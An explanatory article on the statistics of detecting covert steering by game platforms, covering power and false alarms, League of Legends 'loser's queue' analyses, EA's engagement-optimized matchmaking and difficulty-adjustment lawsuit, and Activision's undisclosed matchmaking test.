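# How users can detect covert AI steering when outcomes are inherently noisy

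## Steering, chance and the number of observations needed to tell them apart

Online platforms make many choices that look like luck to their users. Software picks the opponents in a ranked match, the next video in a feed, the price of a carton of eggs and the wording of a chatbot's answer. Users rarely see the reasons for these choices. Most of the results would vary even if the company had no stake in them, so a user who suspects covert steering has trouble telling it from bad luck.

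A player of an online team game loses eight games out of ten in one evening and asks whether the system arranged it. If every game is a fair coin toss, the chance of losing at least eight of ten is 56 in 1,024, or about 5.5%. But if the player keeps playing and counts games in blocks of ten, the chance of at least one such block is 43% in a hundred games and 94% in five hundred. Over a season, a fair system will almost inevitably produce an evening this bad, and a rigged system would produce one too.

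*Steering* here means that a platform chooses or alters outcomes to move users towards an end the platform prefers, such as longer play or a higher price. It is *covert* when the platform does not tell users about it and no single outcome reveals it. *Noise* is the variation that would exist without steering, such as the effect of a teammate's poor connection or an opponent's good day. The *baseline* is the distribution of outcomes without steering. For the player, it is probably a loss rate near 50%, because matchmaking, the software that decides who plays with and against whom, generally aims for even games.

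The player is asking whether the outcomes depart from the baseline, whether the platform caused the departure, and whether it did so intentionally. A record of wins and losses can help answer only the first question. To show cause, someone has to compare cases that differ in the platform's choice and little else. To show intent, they will usually need documents, source code or testimony.

*Individual performance in team-based online games* (Sapienza, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) studied League of Legends, in which two teams of five, mostly strangers, try to destroy each other's base. The game rates players' skill and builds teams of comparable skill, so a player who improves meets better opponents and drifts back towards winning half the time. The platform causes some of that player's losses, but its purpose may only be to make matches even.

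### What a test can tell the player

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually that nothing unusual is happening. Here, it is that the player loses half of all games in the long run. The test produces a P value, which *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. For eight losses in ten games, P is about 0.11 in a "two-sided" test, which also counts equally lopsided runs of wins. The player treats a result as a signal if P is at or below a cut-off chosen beforehand, by convention 0.05, so eight losses in ten do not count as one.

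A signal from a fair system is a *false alarm*, and a cut-off of 0.05 means accepting false alarms in up to 5% of tests on fair systems. A test can also miss real steering. The chance of a miss depends on the number of observations and on the *effect size*, which is how far steering moves outcomes from the baseline. *Statistical power* is the probability that the test detects a real effect of a given size.

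Ten games are too few to reliably detect even heavy rigging. Suppose the system rigged matches so that the player lost 80% of them. A ten-game test flags steering only if the player loses or wins at least nine games, and this player would reach that threshold just 38% of the time, so the test would usually miss the rigging. A non-significant result from a small test is therefore a poor reason to trust a platform. Greenland and colleagues stress that data compatible with the null hypothesis are also compatible with many other hypotheses.

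The usual targets are a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. In *Error control*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, Daniël Lakens traces the 5% to William Gosset's view that a difference of two standard errors was rare enough, and the 80% to Jacob Cohen, who considered false alarms about four times as serious as misses. Cohen hoped researchers would replace the 80% whenever they had grounds for a better figure, and his ratio need not apply to tests of platforms. A player deciding whether to quit a game can tolerate more false alarms, while a regulator about to fine a company should want fewer and will need more data to achieve that.

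### How many games it takes

With a fair chance of 50%, the share of losses in 100 games typically strays about five percentage points from 50 by luck alone. This typical stray (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the baseline probability and n the number of games, so it takes four times as many games to halve it. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the signal starts 1.96 standard errors from the baseline. To have 80% power, the true shift must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that point. The shift, δ, therefore has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

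n ≈ 7.85 × p(1 − p) / δ²

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives a slightly fuller version in *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page on checking whether a factory's rate of defective products has changed. It accounts for the noise changing slightly when the probability shifts, but this hardly matters for small shifts near 50%.

| Shift from a 50% loss rate | Games needed | Time at five games a day |
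|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 785 | about 5 months |
| 2 percentage points | about 4,900 | about 2.7 years |
| 1 percentage point | about 19,600 | almost 11 years |

The number of observations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so halving a tilt quadruples the matches needed to detect it. In the League of Legends data of Sapienza and colleagues, 16,665 of the game's most active players had an average of about 240 matches on record over some twenty months, and the busiest had 1,835. None of them had enough matches to test alone for a two-point tilt at the usual statistical power. A tilt too small for any one player to detect can still benefit whoever applies it across millions of players.

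Large tilts against a known baseline take fewer observations to detect. In December 2020 volunteer moderators investigated whether a Minecraft player known as Dream had improved the odds in speedruns, attempts to finish the game as fast as possible. Any tilt was in the player's favour and no platform was under suspicion, but the arithmetic is the same. One item should have turned up in 5% of trades with a game character and another in 50% of kills of a certain monster. Defector's *lets dive into this minecraft youtuber speedrunning drama* reports that, across six streams, the first item turned up in 42 of 262 trades, where about 13 were expected, and the second in 211 of 305 kills, where about 152 were expected. For departures that large, about fifty observations of each kind would have given 80% power.

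### Why real users do worse than the formula

Anyone could look up Minecraft's odds, but the losing player has to guess the baseline, and 50% may be wrong. Someone who is climbing the ranks, or who insists on playing a weak character, might lose 53% of games without any steering. If this player tests their results against 50%, they will eventually find evidence of steering that isn't happening, and more games will make that false result look stronger.

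Users can estimate the baseline from a comparison group, but this takes more games. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the formula for comparing two proportions. Telling a 55% loss rate from a 50% one at the usual error rates takes about 1,560 games on each side, or roughly 3,100 in all, compared with 785 when the baseline is known. The group also has to be comparable, and its data can go out of date because publishers keep changing their games. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (2021), which draws on 437,000 matches, treats the effect of an update as varying between players. Even a player's own old record may therefore be a poor guide to their current odds.

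Players' own behaviour also affects their results. Sapienza and colleagues split each player's matches into sessions with no break longer than 15 minutes. In sessions of three or more matches, the win rate fell by more than 10% between the first match and the last. When they shuffled the order of the matches, the decline disappeared. They looked only at a mode in which players cannot choose their teammates, and they suggest fatigue, boredom or fading attention as possible causes. Players' decisions about when to stop may also contribute, since the result of the latest match was among the best predictors of whether a player would stop. If people tend to quit after a defeat, sessions will tend to end in defeat even when every game is evenly matched. A player who notices losing more as the evening goes on may therefore be seeing a real pattern that the platform did not cause. Gan adds that the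 standard formulas assume independent observations, and clustering reduces the effective sample. Ten games played tired, in one sitting, give the player less evidence than ten games spread over a fortnight.

The choice of which games to count also matters. People remember selectively, so a tally rebuilt from memory breaks an assumption that Greenland and colleagues insist on, that nobody picked the results for their size. Suspicious players also tend to start counting after a bad run and to include that run. They are then testing a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it, which *Error control* lists among the practices that inflate false alarms.

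Checking repeatedly causes a similar problem. In Lakens's simulation, testing accumulating data five times, each at the 5% level, raised the false-alarm rate to 14%. Someone who can keep collecting and checking data forever, such as a player who recalculates after every loss, will eventually get a false signal.

The moderators in the Minecraft case faced several of these problems at once, because the streams had come to their attention for being lucky. The contents list of the Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) includes separate corrections for when the player stopped, which streams the team examined and which player it picked out. Someone testing their own losses can handle these problems more simply, though tediously, by discarding the games that raised the suspicion, setting the number of new games in advance and testing once at the end.

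### A million testers

Even users who test correctly will produce false alarms if there are enough of them. If a million users of a fair system each correctly run one two-sided test at the 5% level, about 50,000 will get a statistically significant result. Roughly half of those users will have won unusually often and presumably won't complain. The other 25,000 or so will have correctly computed results showing that they lost more than chance readily explains, and any of them can post those results.

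*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* illustrates the same problem with a standard example from genetics. If researchers compare twenty genes between patients and healthy controls, on average one will look significant by luck. A single player runs the same risk by testing weekend games, then games after a purchase, then games with one particular character. According to *Controlling false positive rates in research and its clinical implications*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% with ten tests and 54% with fifteen.

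The Bonferroni correction, the crudest remedy for false positives across many tests, divides the significance cut-off by the number of tests. With a million testers, the cut-off falls from 0.05 to 0.00000005, and each player needs about five times as many games to keep 80% power, or nearly 4,000 to detect a five-point tilt. The correction also requires knowing how many people have tested, which nobody knows on a forum where only people who found a signal post.

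When many users test for steering, false alarms can outnumber real detections. If a platform tilts the games of 1% of its million users, and every user runs a test with 80% power against that tilt and a 5% false-positive rate, the tests would catch 8,000 of the 10,000 steered users but also flag 49,500 of the other 990,000. Only about one positive result in seven would be correct, and a steered user's positive result would look the same as a false alarm.

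### Weighing steering against chance

A P value describes how well the data fit one hypothesis, chance. The player wants to know how much more probable the evidence is under steering than under chance, which is the *likelihood ratio*. *Likelihoods*, another chapter of Lakens's textbook, works through eight heads in ten tosses, which matches the losing player's record that evening. A fair coin gives exactly eight heads with probability 0.044, and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time does so with probability 0.302. The ratio is 6.9, a little under the 8 that the statistician Richard Royall proposed as moderately strong evidence and far below the 32 that he called strong.

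The player still has to combine this evidence with how plausible steering seemed beforehand. Someone who initially put the chance that the system was rigged to that degree at one in a hundred should now put it at about one in fifteen.

Statisticians disagree about whether to prefer P values or likelihood ratios. *On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) holds that P values cannot measure the strength of evidence, since they depend on the probabilities of outcomes that never occurred. Greenland and colleagues report that many statisticians do not accept likelihood ratios as the gold standard and value P values for helping to control errors. Likelihood ratios have one practical advantage for suspicious users, who must state exactly what they suspect in order to calculate one. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*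 (2021) points out that one cannot calculate the probability of two heads in ten tosses of an unfair coin without specifying how unfair it is.

The 80% in the example gives the highest possible ratio because it matches the loss rate the player saw. If the system instead raised the loss rate to 55%, the same evening's results would give a ratio of 1.7. At 52%, the ratio would be 1.3, which is almost no evidence of steering.

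Likelihood ratios from independent observations multiply, so users can combine, or *pool*, their records into one test. If a friend on the same system lost four games of ten, that record favours a fair system over an 80% loss rate by about 37 to 1, and the two records together favour it by more than 5 to 1. Pooling can also produce strong evidence from records that are weak individually. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with a P value of 0.10, that combine to 0.01. Similarly, 79 players who contribute ten games each have enough data to test for a five-point tilt that they all share, provided they submit every game and not just those from frustrating sessions.

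In a competitive game, every match has a winning side and a losing side, so the loss rate across all players is 50% however players are matched. Pooled records can therefore reveal steering only if testers look at who loses and when, for instance whether defeats follow one another more often than they would by chance.

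## League of Legends: players test whether losing streaks are arranged

Many League of Legends players believe in a "loser's queue", in which the matchmaking software gives worse teammates to players who start losing, so that they keep losing. *LoL developer says the ‘Loser’s Queue’ doesn’t exist*, an article on the German gaming site MeinMMO, describes the motive that believers attribute to the company. They think players on a winning streak play more because they are winning, and players on a losing streak play more to reach the rank they think they deserve. According to Gamepressure's *Does LoL Have 'Losers Queue'?*, believers often offer as evidence a screenshot of one match in which the poster has excellent statistics and the rest of the team has terrible ones. Such matches happen under any system, and people have little reason to post the ones in which they played badly.

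The game's developer, Riot Games, denies the theory. In February 2024 its lead gameplay designer, Matt Leung-Harrison, wrote on X that the loser's queue does not exist and that in ranked games "we match you on your rating and that's all". The rating is a hidden estimate of skill, separate from the rank that players see. According to Leung-Harrison, players who start losing after many wins have just reached better opponents. Dot Esports' *Get good* treated the post as conclusive, but a company that did run a loser's queue would probably deny it too. Replies collected by MeinMMO include "I refuse to believe that" and an accusation of lying.

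### How long a streak luck can produce

Players who complain about the loser's queue often report ten losses in a row. If each game were a fair coin flip, a player would have roughly a 38% chance of at least one such streak in 1,000 games, although the chance of losing any particular ten games is 1 in 1,024. A streak can begin with the first game or after any win, and the probability of a win followed by ten losses is 1 in 2,048. There are 990 places for this to happen, so the average number of streaks is about 0.48, and the chance of at least one is roughly 1 − e^(−0.48). For someone who loses 53% of games, that chance is about 56%.

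Long streaks can occur more often than chance predicts without anyone arranging them. *From streaks to synergies* (2026), a study of NBA basketball, found that winning streaks of six games were about 15% more common than expected by chance, although no matchmaking software picks the teams' opponents. If League of Legends also had more long streaks than chance predicts, that would be a reason to look further, but it would not establish steering.

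### Dupourqué's test

Simon Dupourqué, an astrophysicist, has tested the theory twice. MeinMMO's *Astrophysics student analyzes 100,000 matches in LoL to debunk a popular excuse* reported that in 2023 he collected 100,000 matches from the high Master rank and compiled the histories of 1,000 randomly chosen players. Their streaks looked like those produced by tossing a coin weighted by each player's win rate. He then repeated the work with more games, players of all ranks and a better method, and asked three colleagues from his doctorate to review it informally.

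He could not check directly whether losing players get worse teammates. He explains in *A bit of theory*, the methods section of his write-up, that he would have needed the earlier matches of everyone in each game. Riot's public data interface limits requests per minute, so collecting those histories would have taken far too long. He instead tested whether a loss makes another loss more likely, which is the effect a loser's queue should have on results.

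Dupourqué compared each game with the one before it, so the next game counts whenever the player comes back. Players who quit after a defeat therefore do not distort this measure, but they may have distorted the win rates that Sapienza and colleagues found within playing sessions.

He began with 100 players from each of 31 ranked divisions and took 85 games from each player, or 263,500 games. Every player had completed at least 200 games in the current split, a part of the competitive season. Few players are in the lowest and highest ranks, so equal numbers from each division would have overrepresented them. He cut the sample to match the real distribution of ranks, which left about 2,100 players and 178,500 games.

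He then modelled each player's history as a *Markov chain*, in which the probability of the next result depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. With a memory of zero games, the model is a coin toss. With a memory of one, it has two probabilities to estimate, the chance of winning after a win and after a loss. With a memory of four, it has sixteen, one for each possible sequence of four results.

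A longer memory lets a model fit past games more closely, but some of what it fits will be noise. Dupourqué therefore scored each model by how well it predicted results left out of the fitting. If a loser's queue responded to streaks, a model with a long memory should predict best, and the win probabilities it estimates should be well away from 50%.

Before turning to real games, he tried the method on three sets of simulated histories, each with 400 players and 85 games per player. *Validating the approach* describes them:

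- In the fair set, every game was a coin toss.
- In the "obvious" rigged set, the chance of winning depended on the last four results. It fell to about 31% after four straight losses and rose to about 69% after four straight wins.
- In the "nasty" set, the strength of the rigging varied between players, so most would notice little and a few would suffer long streaks. Averaged over players, the chance of winning after four straight losses was about 46%.

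The method correctly picked a memory of zero for the fair set and four for both rigged sets. About 34,000 games were therefore enough to detect rigging of these sizes. The simulations did not show whether the method would detect much weaker rigging.

### What he found

The best model for the real games based the chance of winning each game only on the result of the previous one. *Application to true data* reports a 50.12% chance of winning after a win and a 50.60% chance of losing after a loss, each ± 0.17 points. The longest streaks were 16 wins and 17 losses. Fair coin tosses could produce similar streaks. If 2,100 people each tossed a coin 85 times, the chance that at least one would get 17 or more tails in a row is about 43%.

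The margin of 0.17 is one standard error. The extra 0.12 points after a win are well within it, but the extra 0.60 points after a loss are about 3.5 times the margin, which luck alone would rarely produce. So results seem to depend slightly on the previous game. This dependence would raise the chance of at least one ten-game losing run in 1,000 games from 38% to about 41%, which is far too little to explain the streaks that players complain about.

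Dupourqué favors the explanation that players play worse after losing. He argues that if Riot built this effect to keep people playing, it did so incompetently, because a player would notice it only once or twice in several hundred games. He says he cannot disprove the loser's queue without looking at the matchmaking source code.

Differences in skill between players may also explain the result. iTero's *LoL*, a separate analysis of 100,000 games, found that players who had just lost twice won 48.8% of their next games, but warned against reading this as an effect of losing. People who have just lost twice are more likely to be weak players, so they would win less often anyway. The same could be true in Dupourqué's data, because he fitted one set of probabilities to a mixture of players. If their true win rates had a standard deviation of a little over four percentage points, independent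 games would produce the whole difference he found between results after wins and after losses. The 0.60 points are therefore better read as a rough upper limit on any steering shared by the whole sample than as a measurement of it, unless something else was hiding a larger effect.

Ordinary matchmaking could partly hide a small deliberate push toward losing streaks. Losing lowers a player's rating, which should bring easier opponents and make the next game slightly more winnable. For the push to stay hidden, it would have to be small or be cancelled almost exactly by this effect, and in either case players would not experience the long streaks that the theory is supposed to explain.

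### Why players could not have found this alone

With 1,000 games, a player has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 4.4 points in their overall loss rate. A loser's queue would affect only games that follow a loss, which are about half of the total. With those 500 games, the smallest shift the player could reliably detect is 6.3 points. Detecting a 0.6-point shift would take about 54,500 games that follow a loss, or 109,000 games in total, which is 60 years of play at five games a day.

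Dupourqué had about 88,000 games that followed a loss, enough to reliably detect a shift of about half a percentage point in win rate. He pooled these games from 2,100 players, so he could reliably detect a shift that small only if it affected players in general.

Steering is also harder to detect when it depends on something rarer than a single loss. If the software intervened only after four straight losses, about 10,600 games in the sample would be relevant. Even a test limited to those games could reliably detect only shifts of about 1.4 points or more.

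### Steering that the analysis could miss

The most popular comment on the 2023 analysis joked that Riot's chief executive had put its writer, and nobody else, in the loser's queue, so a sample of 100,000 games could not show it. The statistical point is sound. Suppose that 21 of Dupourqué's 2,100 players, or 1%, had a 70% chance of losing after every loss. Even rigging this drastic would raise the pooled rate of losing after a loss by only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is hard to tell from noise. Each of the 21 could detect it alone with about fifty games that followed a loss, but on a forum their results would be hard to pick out from the false alarms.

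The "nasty" simulation only partly addresses this objection because its rigging, though uneven, still affected the average player. A system that rigged matches for only 1% of players would be much harder to detect in pooled data.

The 200-game minimum is another limitation. A company that wanted to use matchmaking to keep people from quitting would probably focus on players who seemed about to quit, and many of them never play 200 games in a split. Committed players are the easiest to study, but a company may have the least reason to steer them.

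Such a sample can miss a real disadvantage. Riot Games' */dev* (2024), a post about that year's matchmaking changes, gives a win rate of about 46% both for new players and for those returning to ranked games. Riot describes this as a fault in how it places players, says it is aiming for 50%, and would seem to gain little from making newcomers lose. Still, the four-point shortfall is more than six times as large as the shift Dupourqué found after a loss, and his selection rule would have excluded many of the players affected. A newcomer would need about 1,200 games to detect it, which is more than anyone plays while still new.

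The theory is about teammates, and wins and losses also don't directly measure how good a player's teammates were. A system could give losing players weaker teammates and equally weak opponents, and the results would stay even. Players might reasonably dislike those games, but the software would not be making them lose. Checking for this would require the ratings of all ten players in each match at the moment the system formed the teams. Riot has those ratings, but outsiders have to estimate them.

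### The study of top players

*Streaks and Coping* (Deng, Trepanowski et al., 2024) analysed 597,680 matches from top players. Winning streaks correlated with better performance and losing streaks with worse performance, and both correlations were statistically significant but small. Significance alone means little here because, with that many independent results, even a win rate about 0.2 percentage points away from 50% would usually be significant.

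The study also found that players tended to keep the same character and map position while winning and to switch while losing. Those who stuck to their choices performed better overall, so switching during a losing streak may make the next game harder. Players also took longer breaks after both winning and losing streaks. Longer breaks were associated with slightly better performance after losses, but made no significant difference after wins.

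This fits fatigue or frustration better than it fits a loser's queue. There is no obvious reason for software that counts losses to treat a player differently after a break, although someone could design it that way. iTero's results on breaks are less consistent. Among players in Gold, a middle rank, who had lost twice, those who started another game immediately had the lowest win rate, and those who took a short break had the highest. In Diamond I, near the top of the ranking, players who took short breaks did worse than those who kept playing.

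Deng and colleagues did not set out to test for steering, and their data cannot rule it out, because a player's performance also depends on the quality of the team. They recommend that later studies include other skill levels and regions. Dupourqué's sample covers all ranks, so the two studies partly make up for each other's limits. Neither found a large effect of streaks.

### A matchmaker that keeps changing

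Both studies describe the system as it was in 2024 or earlier. *Change is Hard* (2026), which compares how people play League of Legends and another Riot game, found that individual players had a median win rate of 50.55% in League's ranked games. Matchmaking by skill should produce a rate like this, but the rate can't show whether losing streaks are arranged, because a player who lost fifty games in a row and then won fifty would also have a win rate of 50%.

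In August 2026 Riot's Leung-Harrison confirmed that, as players had suspected for years, the system gives two friends who queue together somewhat harder matches to offset their advantage in communication. Sheep Esports' *Does Duo Queue put you at a disadvantage in Ranked?* (2026) reports basically no penalty below the Emerald rank, a slight one around Emerald and Diamond, and a larger one higher up. If the adjustment already existed in 2024, the statement that Riot matched players on "rating and that's all" was at best a simplification.

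The news revived talk of the loser's queue. Players can reasonably trust Riot's general assurances a little less after this, but the adjustment is meant to make games even and does not respond to losing streaks. Sheep Esports found no evidence that a loser's queue exists.

Some of the newer rules do use a player's past behaviour. According to Inven Global's *'LoL' Autofill Matchmaking Hits 91%, Dodge Rate Drops to 3%*, someone who abandons a match before it starts must now play a position they did not choose in their next game. Riot announced this rule, so it is not covert, but it could create links between consecutive games that would not appear in Dupourqué's data. Anyone repeating his analysis on 2026 games would have to account for it.

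Evidence seems to have changed few minds. MeinMMO's *LoL*, a report on the 178,500-game analysis, quotes a reader who thought the analysis would convince only those who already agreed. Dupourqué suspects that some believers overestimate their skill and blame matchmaking for holding them back. In a 2023 survey of 267 ranked players, summarised by Tampere University, players blamed their failure to climb on others, but also on their own lack of time or motivation.

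He also gives a less insulting reason. The visible rank and the hidden rating can diverge, especially early in a season, and players then win or lose many games in a row while the two converge. A player who sees only the rank can't tell that this is happening. The gap is about to grow. *League of Legends Will Reset Every Visual Rank to Iron IV* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that every player will start January 2027 at the lowest visible rank, while the hidden rating that decides their matches will stay the same.

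## Electronic Arts and Activision: what game companies know that players cannot see

Riot's hidden rating is one of many things a game company knows that its players don't. A company can also estimate how likely each player is to quit after the next match, or change the matchmaking for half of its players and compare the two halves. Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes the FIFA, Madden and NHL sports games, and Activision, which publishes the shooting game Call of Duty, have both publicly described such work.

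### Choosing opponents to keep people playing

The loser's queue theory assumes that a company could use matchmaking to keep people playing. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, worked out a way to do it, which they call engagement-optimized matchmaking. Four of the seven authors worked at EA, and the lead author was an intern there. They argue that even matches are not always the best way to hold on to players. In an EA game that they do not name, the share of players who stopped for at least a week depended on their last three results:

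| Last three results, in order | Share who then stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Suppose a player who has lost two straight matches faces one who has won two straight. Over 100 such matches, about 7.5 players would stop playing for a week if the player on the losing streak always won, and about 8.8 would if the player on the winning streak always did. A company that wants to keep as many players as possible should therefore match players on losing streaks with opponents they can beat.

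The method does this for everyone in the queue at once. It treats each waiting player as a point in a graph and connects every two points with a line. The weight of a line is the combined risk that the two players quit if they meet:

weight(A, B) = Σ P(result) × [risk of A quitting after it + risk of B quitting after it]

The sum covers a win, a loss and a draw. The probability of each result comes from the players' skill ratings, and the risk of quitting comes from a model of how players with similar records behaved. An algorithm then pairs all the players to minimize the total weight. The company can also choose a different goal, such as playing time "or even spending".

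Based on the figures in the table, this would be close to the opposite of a loser's queue. A player who had just lost twice would tend to get an easier opponent, so long losing streaks would become rarer. If League of Legends worked this way, a loss should make another loss less likely, but Dupourqué found that it made another loss slightly more likely.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million one-on-one matches, which 1.68 million people played in the first half of 2016. They drew pools of 100 to 500 simulated players, paired them, and used the models to simulate who won and who quit, repeating this 10,000 times for each pool size. Quitting meant not playing again within eight hours. In pools of 500, an average of 261.2 players stayed under the new method, 259.2 under equal-skill matching and 259.7 under random pairing. Across pools of 200 or more, the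 method kept about 0.7% more players than equal-skill matching. Chen and colleagues report a range of 0.3% to 1.1%, but the highest figure in their results table is 0.9%. In pools of 100, the method did slightly worse than equal-skill matching.

No real player took part in this test. The simulation used the same model of quitting to choose the pairs and to determine who quit, so it could not test whether the model was right. The model also comes from records in which wins and losses were not randomly assigned, and people who lose three times in a row may differ from other players in ways that would make them quit anyway. The paper is good evidence that EA staff studied the idea with data from a real game, but it does not show that EA ever used it in one.

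*Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, a later study by Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, applies a similar idea to chess. It begins with a simple model in which players are either strong or weak, the strong always beat the weak, and people quit after two straight losses. If everyone plays an equal, a player who has just won stays for another five rounds on average, and one who has just lost stays for three. The matchmaker can keep players longer by pairing a strong player who has just lost with a weak player who has just won. The weak player is certain to lose, but neither player then has two losses in a row, so both stay.

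They then fitted a more realistic model to records from the online chess platform Lichess. The data set covered 5.4 million matches, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing, Study Finds* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. The best policy produced 4% to 6% more engagement, measured as the number of active players added up over all rounds, than skill-based matching. With other starting mixes of players, the gain ranged from 3.2% to 6.9%. INFORMS also reports gains of up to 50%, but only under certain theoretical conditions. These results are also calculations, and nobody on Lichess played under the new policy.

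The two studies differ on how much the gains accumulate. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2017 that an advantage of 0.7% per match would grow to 15% over twenty matches. But in their simulation only about 52% of players stay after each match, so almost nobody would play twenty. Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei proved that in their model the total benefit is finite under any policy.

Their study also covers bots, computer-controlled opponents that a company can use to influence engagement. Bots could be easier to detect than clever pairing. When a person beats a bot, no other person loses, so if bots lost more often than they won, the pooled loss rate of human players would drop below the usual 50%.

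### The patent and the lawsuit

A company can also make the game itself easier or harder without changing the opponent. In March 2018, EA received a patent on a way to do this. *Dynamic difficulty adjustment* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2018) describes software that predicts how long someone will keep playing and adjusts the difficulty, in some versions so that the change is "undetectable by a user". Four of the inventors had also worked on the 2017 matchmaking paper.

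On 9 November 2020 three customers sued EA in federal court in California, alleging that it secretly used difficulty adjustment in the 2017 to 2021 editions of FIFA, Madden NFL and NHL (*Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc*, 2020). They were mainly concerned with Ultimate Team, a mode in which people build a team from packs of random player cards, which they can buy with real money. They argued that if the software sometimes made a footballer rated 90 play like a worse one, customers would think their teams were too weak and buy more packs.

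The complaint contains no match data. Its main evidence is the patent, and a patent shows only that a company has devised something and wants to stop others from copying it. The suspicion had some basis, however, because EA had used the technique elsewhere. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), by Su Xue, Meng Wu and colleagues at EA, describes a system already running in several of the company's games. The system raised engagement by up to 9% and had a neutral effect on revenue. The paper's example is level-based games, which are quite different from an online football match between two people.

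Match data might not have helped the plaintiffs much. The adjustment they suspected depends on the company's prediction of who is about to stop playing. Players cannot see that prediction, so they can't separate adjusted matches from normal ones to compare them. They would also need to know how often a 90-rated footballer's passes should succeed against a particular opponent. The plaintiffs themselves wrote that EA had exclusive knowledge of the facts, and that without a court order it would be "impossible" for them to tell whether future editions adjusted the difficulty.

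EA called the claims "baseless", and the plaintiffs dropped the case on 11 February 2021, as Forbes-Calvin reported in *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA dropped*. In *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, EA wrote that it had given the plaintiffs "detailed technical information" and let them speak to its engineers, and that this confirmed that Ultimate Team has no difficulty adjustment or scripting.

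The plaintiffs probably learned more from this inspection than they could have from any number of matches. They were seeking money from EA, so they had a reason to continue if the engineers' answers seemed evasive, but they gave up after three months. That is evidence in EA's favour, though much weaker than a court's finding, because people also drop lawsuits that look expensive or hard to win. EA did not specify whether the plaintiffs saw source code and match logs or only heard explanations of them.

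Other players had only EA's account. GamesIndustry.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' loot box lawsuit against EA dropped* and PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers* both relied on the company's statement for the outcome and quoted nothing from the plaintiffs about what they had learned. PC Gamer noted that a FIFA creative director had already denied in 2017 that the game reacts to players' performance. That denial should be more credible now that three plaintiffs and their lawyers have looked into the matter and withdrawn, but their withdrawal gives other players nothing they can check for themselves.

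EA says that its patented technology was never in FIFA, Madden or NHL, and that nothing similar adjusts the gameplay in Ultimate Team matches, but it does not mention matchmaking in the statement. A company could truthfully deny changing the difficulty of a match while choosing the opponent to keep someone playing. There is no evidence that EA did so in these games, but the inspection, as EA describes it, would not have settled the question. The inspection also took place in early 2021, so for later editions players have to rely on EA's promise that the technology "never will be" in them.

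### Activision's test

Activision has published more, though only after the fact. In early 2024 it ran an A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions of a service, in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. VGC's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024) reports that the company did not inform players. Activision described the test that summer in a white paper, *Matchmaking Series* (2024).

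Call of Duty's matchmaking prioritizes a good connection and a short wait over skill and several other factors. Activision loosened the limits on skill differences within a match for half of the players in North America and kept the usual settings for the other half. After a month, it divided the players into ten equal-sized groups by skill and compared the two halves within each group.

| Measure | Change when skill counted for less |
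|---|---|
| Players returning within 14 days | Down for 90% of players, up for the most skilled 10% |
| Quitting in mid-match | Up for 80% of players, down for the most skilled 10% |
| Blowouts (team deathmatch wins by more than 30 points) | Up for everyone |
| Kills per minute | Down for the least skilled 20–30%, up for the most skilled 10%, no significant change in between |

The white paper gives the sizes of these changes only in bar charts. According to the paper, the effect on returning players "may appear small" but would compound, because as weak players left, average players would become the weakest of those remaining and start leaving too.

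Some news reports made the changes sound far larger than they were. McEvoy, in *Over 90% of Call of Duty players play less without skills-based matchmaking*, wrote that the quit rate "rose by 80%", but 80% was the share of players among whom it rose. PC Gamer's *Activision secretly experimented on 50% of Call of Duty players* reported that over 90% of the players in the test played less. In fact, the return rate fell in nine of the ten skill groups. If it fell from 80% to 79% in each, only one more player in a hundred would have stayed away. Activision may have added to the confusion by writing in its summary on the Call of Duty website that 90% of players "did not return at a higher rate", although the rate describes a group of players.

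The white paper has weaknesses too. Activision chose which tests to publish, and the text gives neither the number of players nor a margin of error. The company sorted players by their skill during the test, and the test itself may have affected that skill. Friends assigned to different groups can also play together, which mixes the two, a problem Activision left for a later paper.

Still, the main result is plausible. Activision says it has run tests like this at various times over five years, and that an earlier one also reduced the number of players. When it tightened skill matching instead, fewer people quit matches, but highly skilled players had a worse time, and Activision did not keep the change. The chess study also supports this result. In its checks with different starting populations, random pairing produced 1.5% to 7.8% less engagement than skill-based matching. In EA's simulation,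 random pairing did about as well as skill-based matching, so the effect may depend on the game.

Given those earlier results, Activision also had reason to expect the treated half of players to play less. The test was covert, but it's a stretch to call it steering, since it probably moved players away from what the company wanted. It did measure how well the usual settings keep people playing, which a company needs to know if it wants to steer them.

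### Why the company could see it and players could not

Each player in the treated half had only one observation, whether they came back within 14 days, and could not know what they would have done with the usual settings.

Blowouts are easier to count, but a month has too few matches to reliably detect a modest increase. Suppose 20% of a player's matches were blowouts before the test, and the player compared 300 matches from the month before with 300 from the month of the test. They would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the share of blowouts rose to about 30%. Even if they detected one, they could not rule out other causes, such as new maps or a different group of friends.

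Activision could detect much smaller changes. If each half contained a million players, with 100,000 in each skill group, and the normal return rate was 80%, the company could reliably detect a change of half a percentage point within a single group. That is a net change of one player in 200, and even the company could not identify which players were affected.

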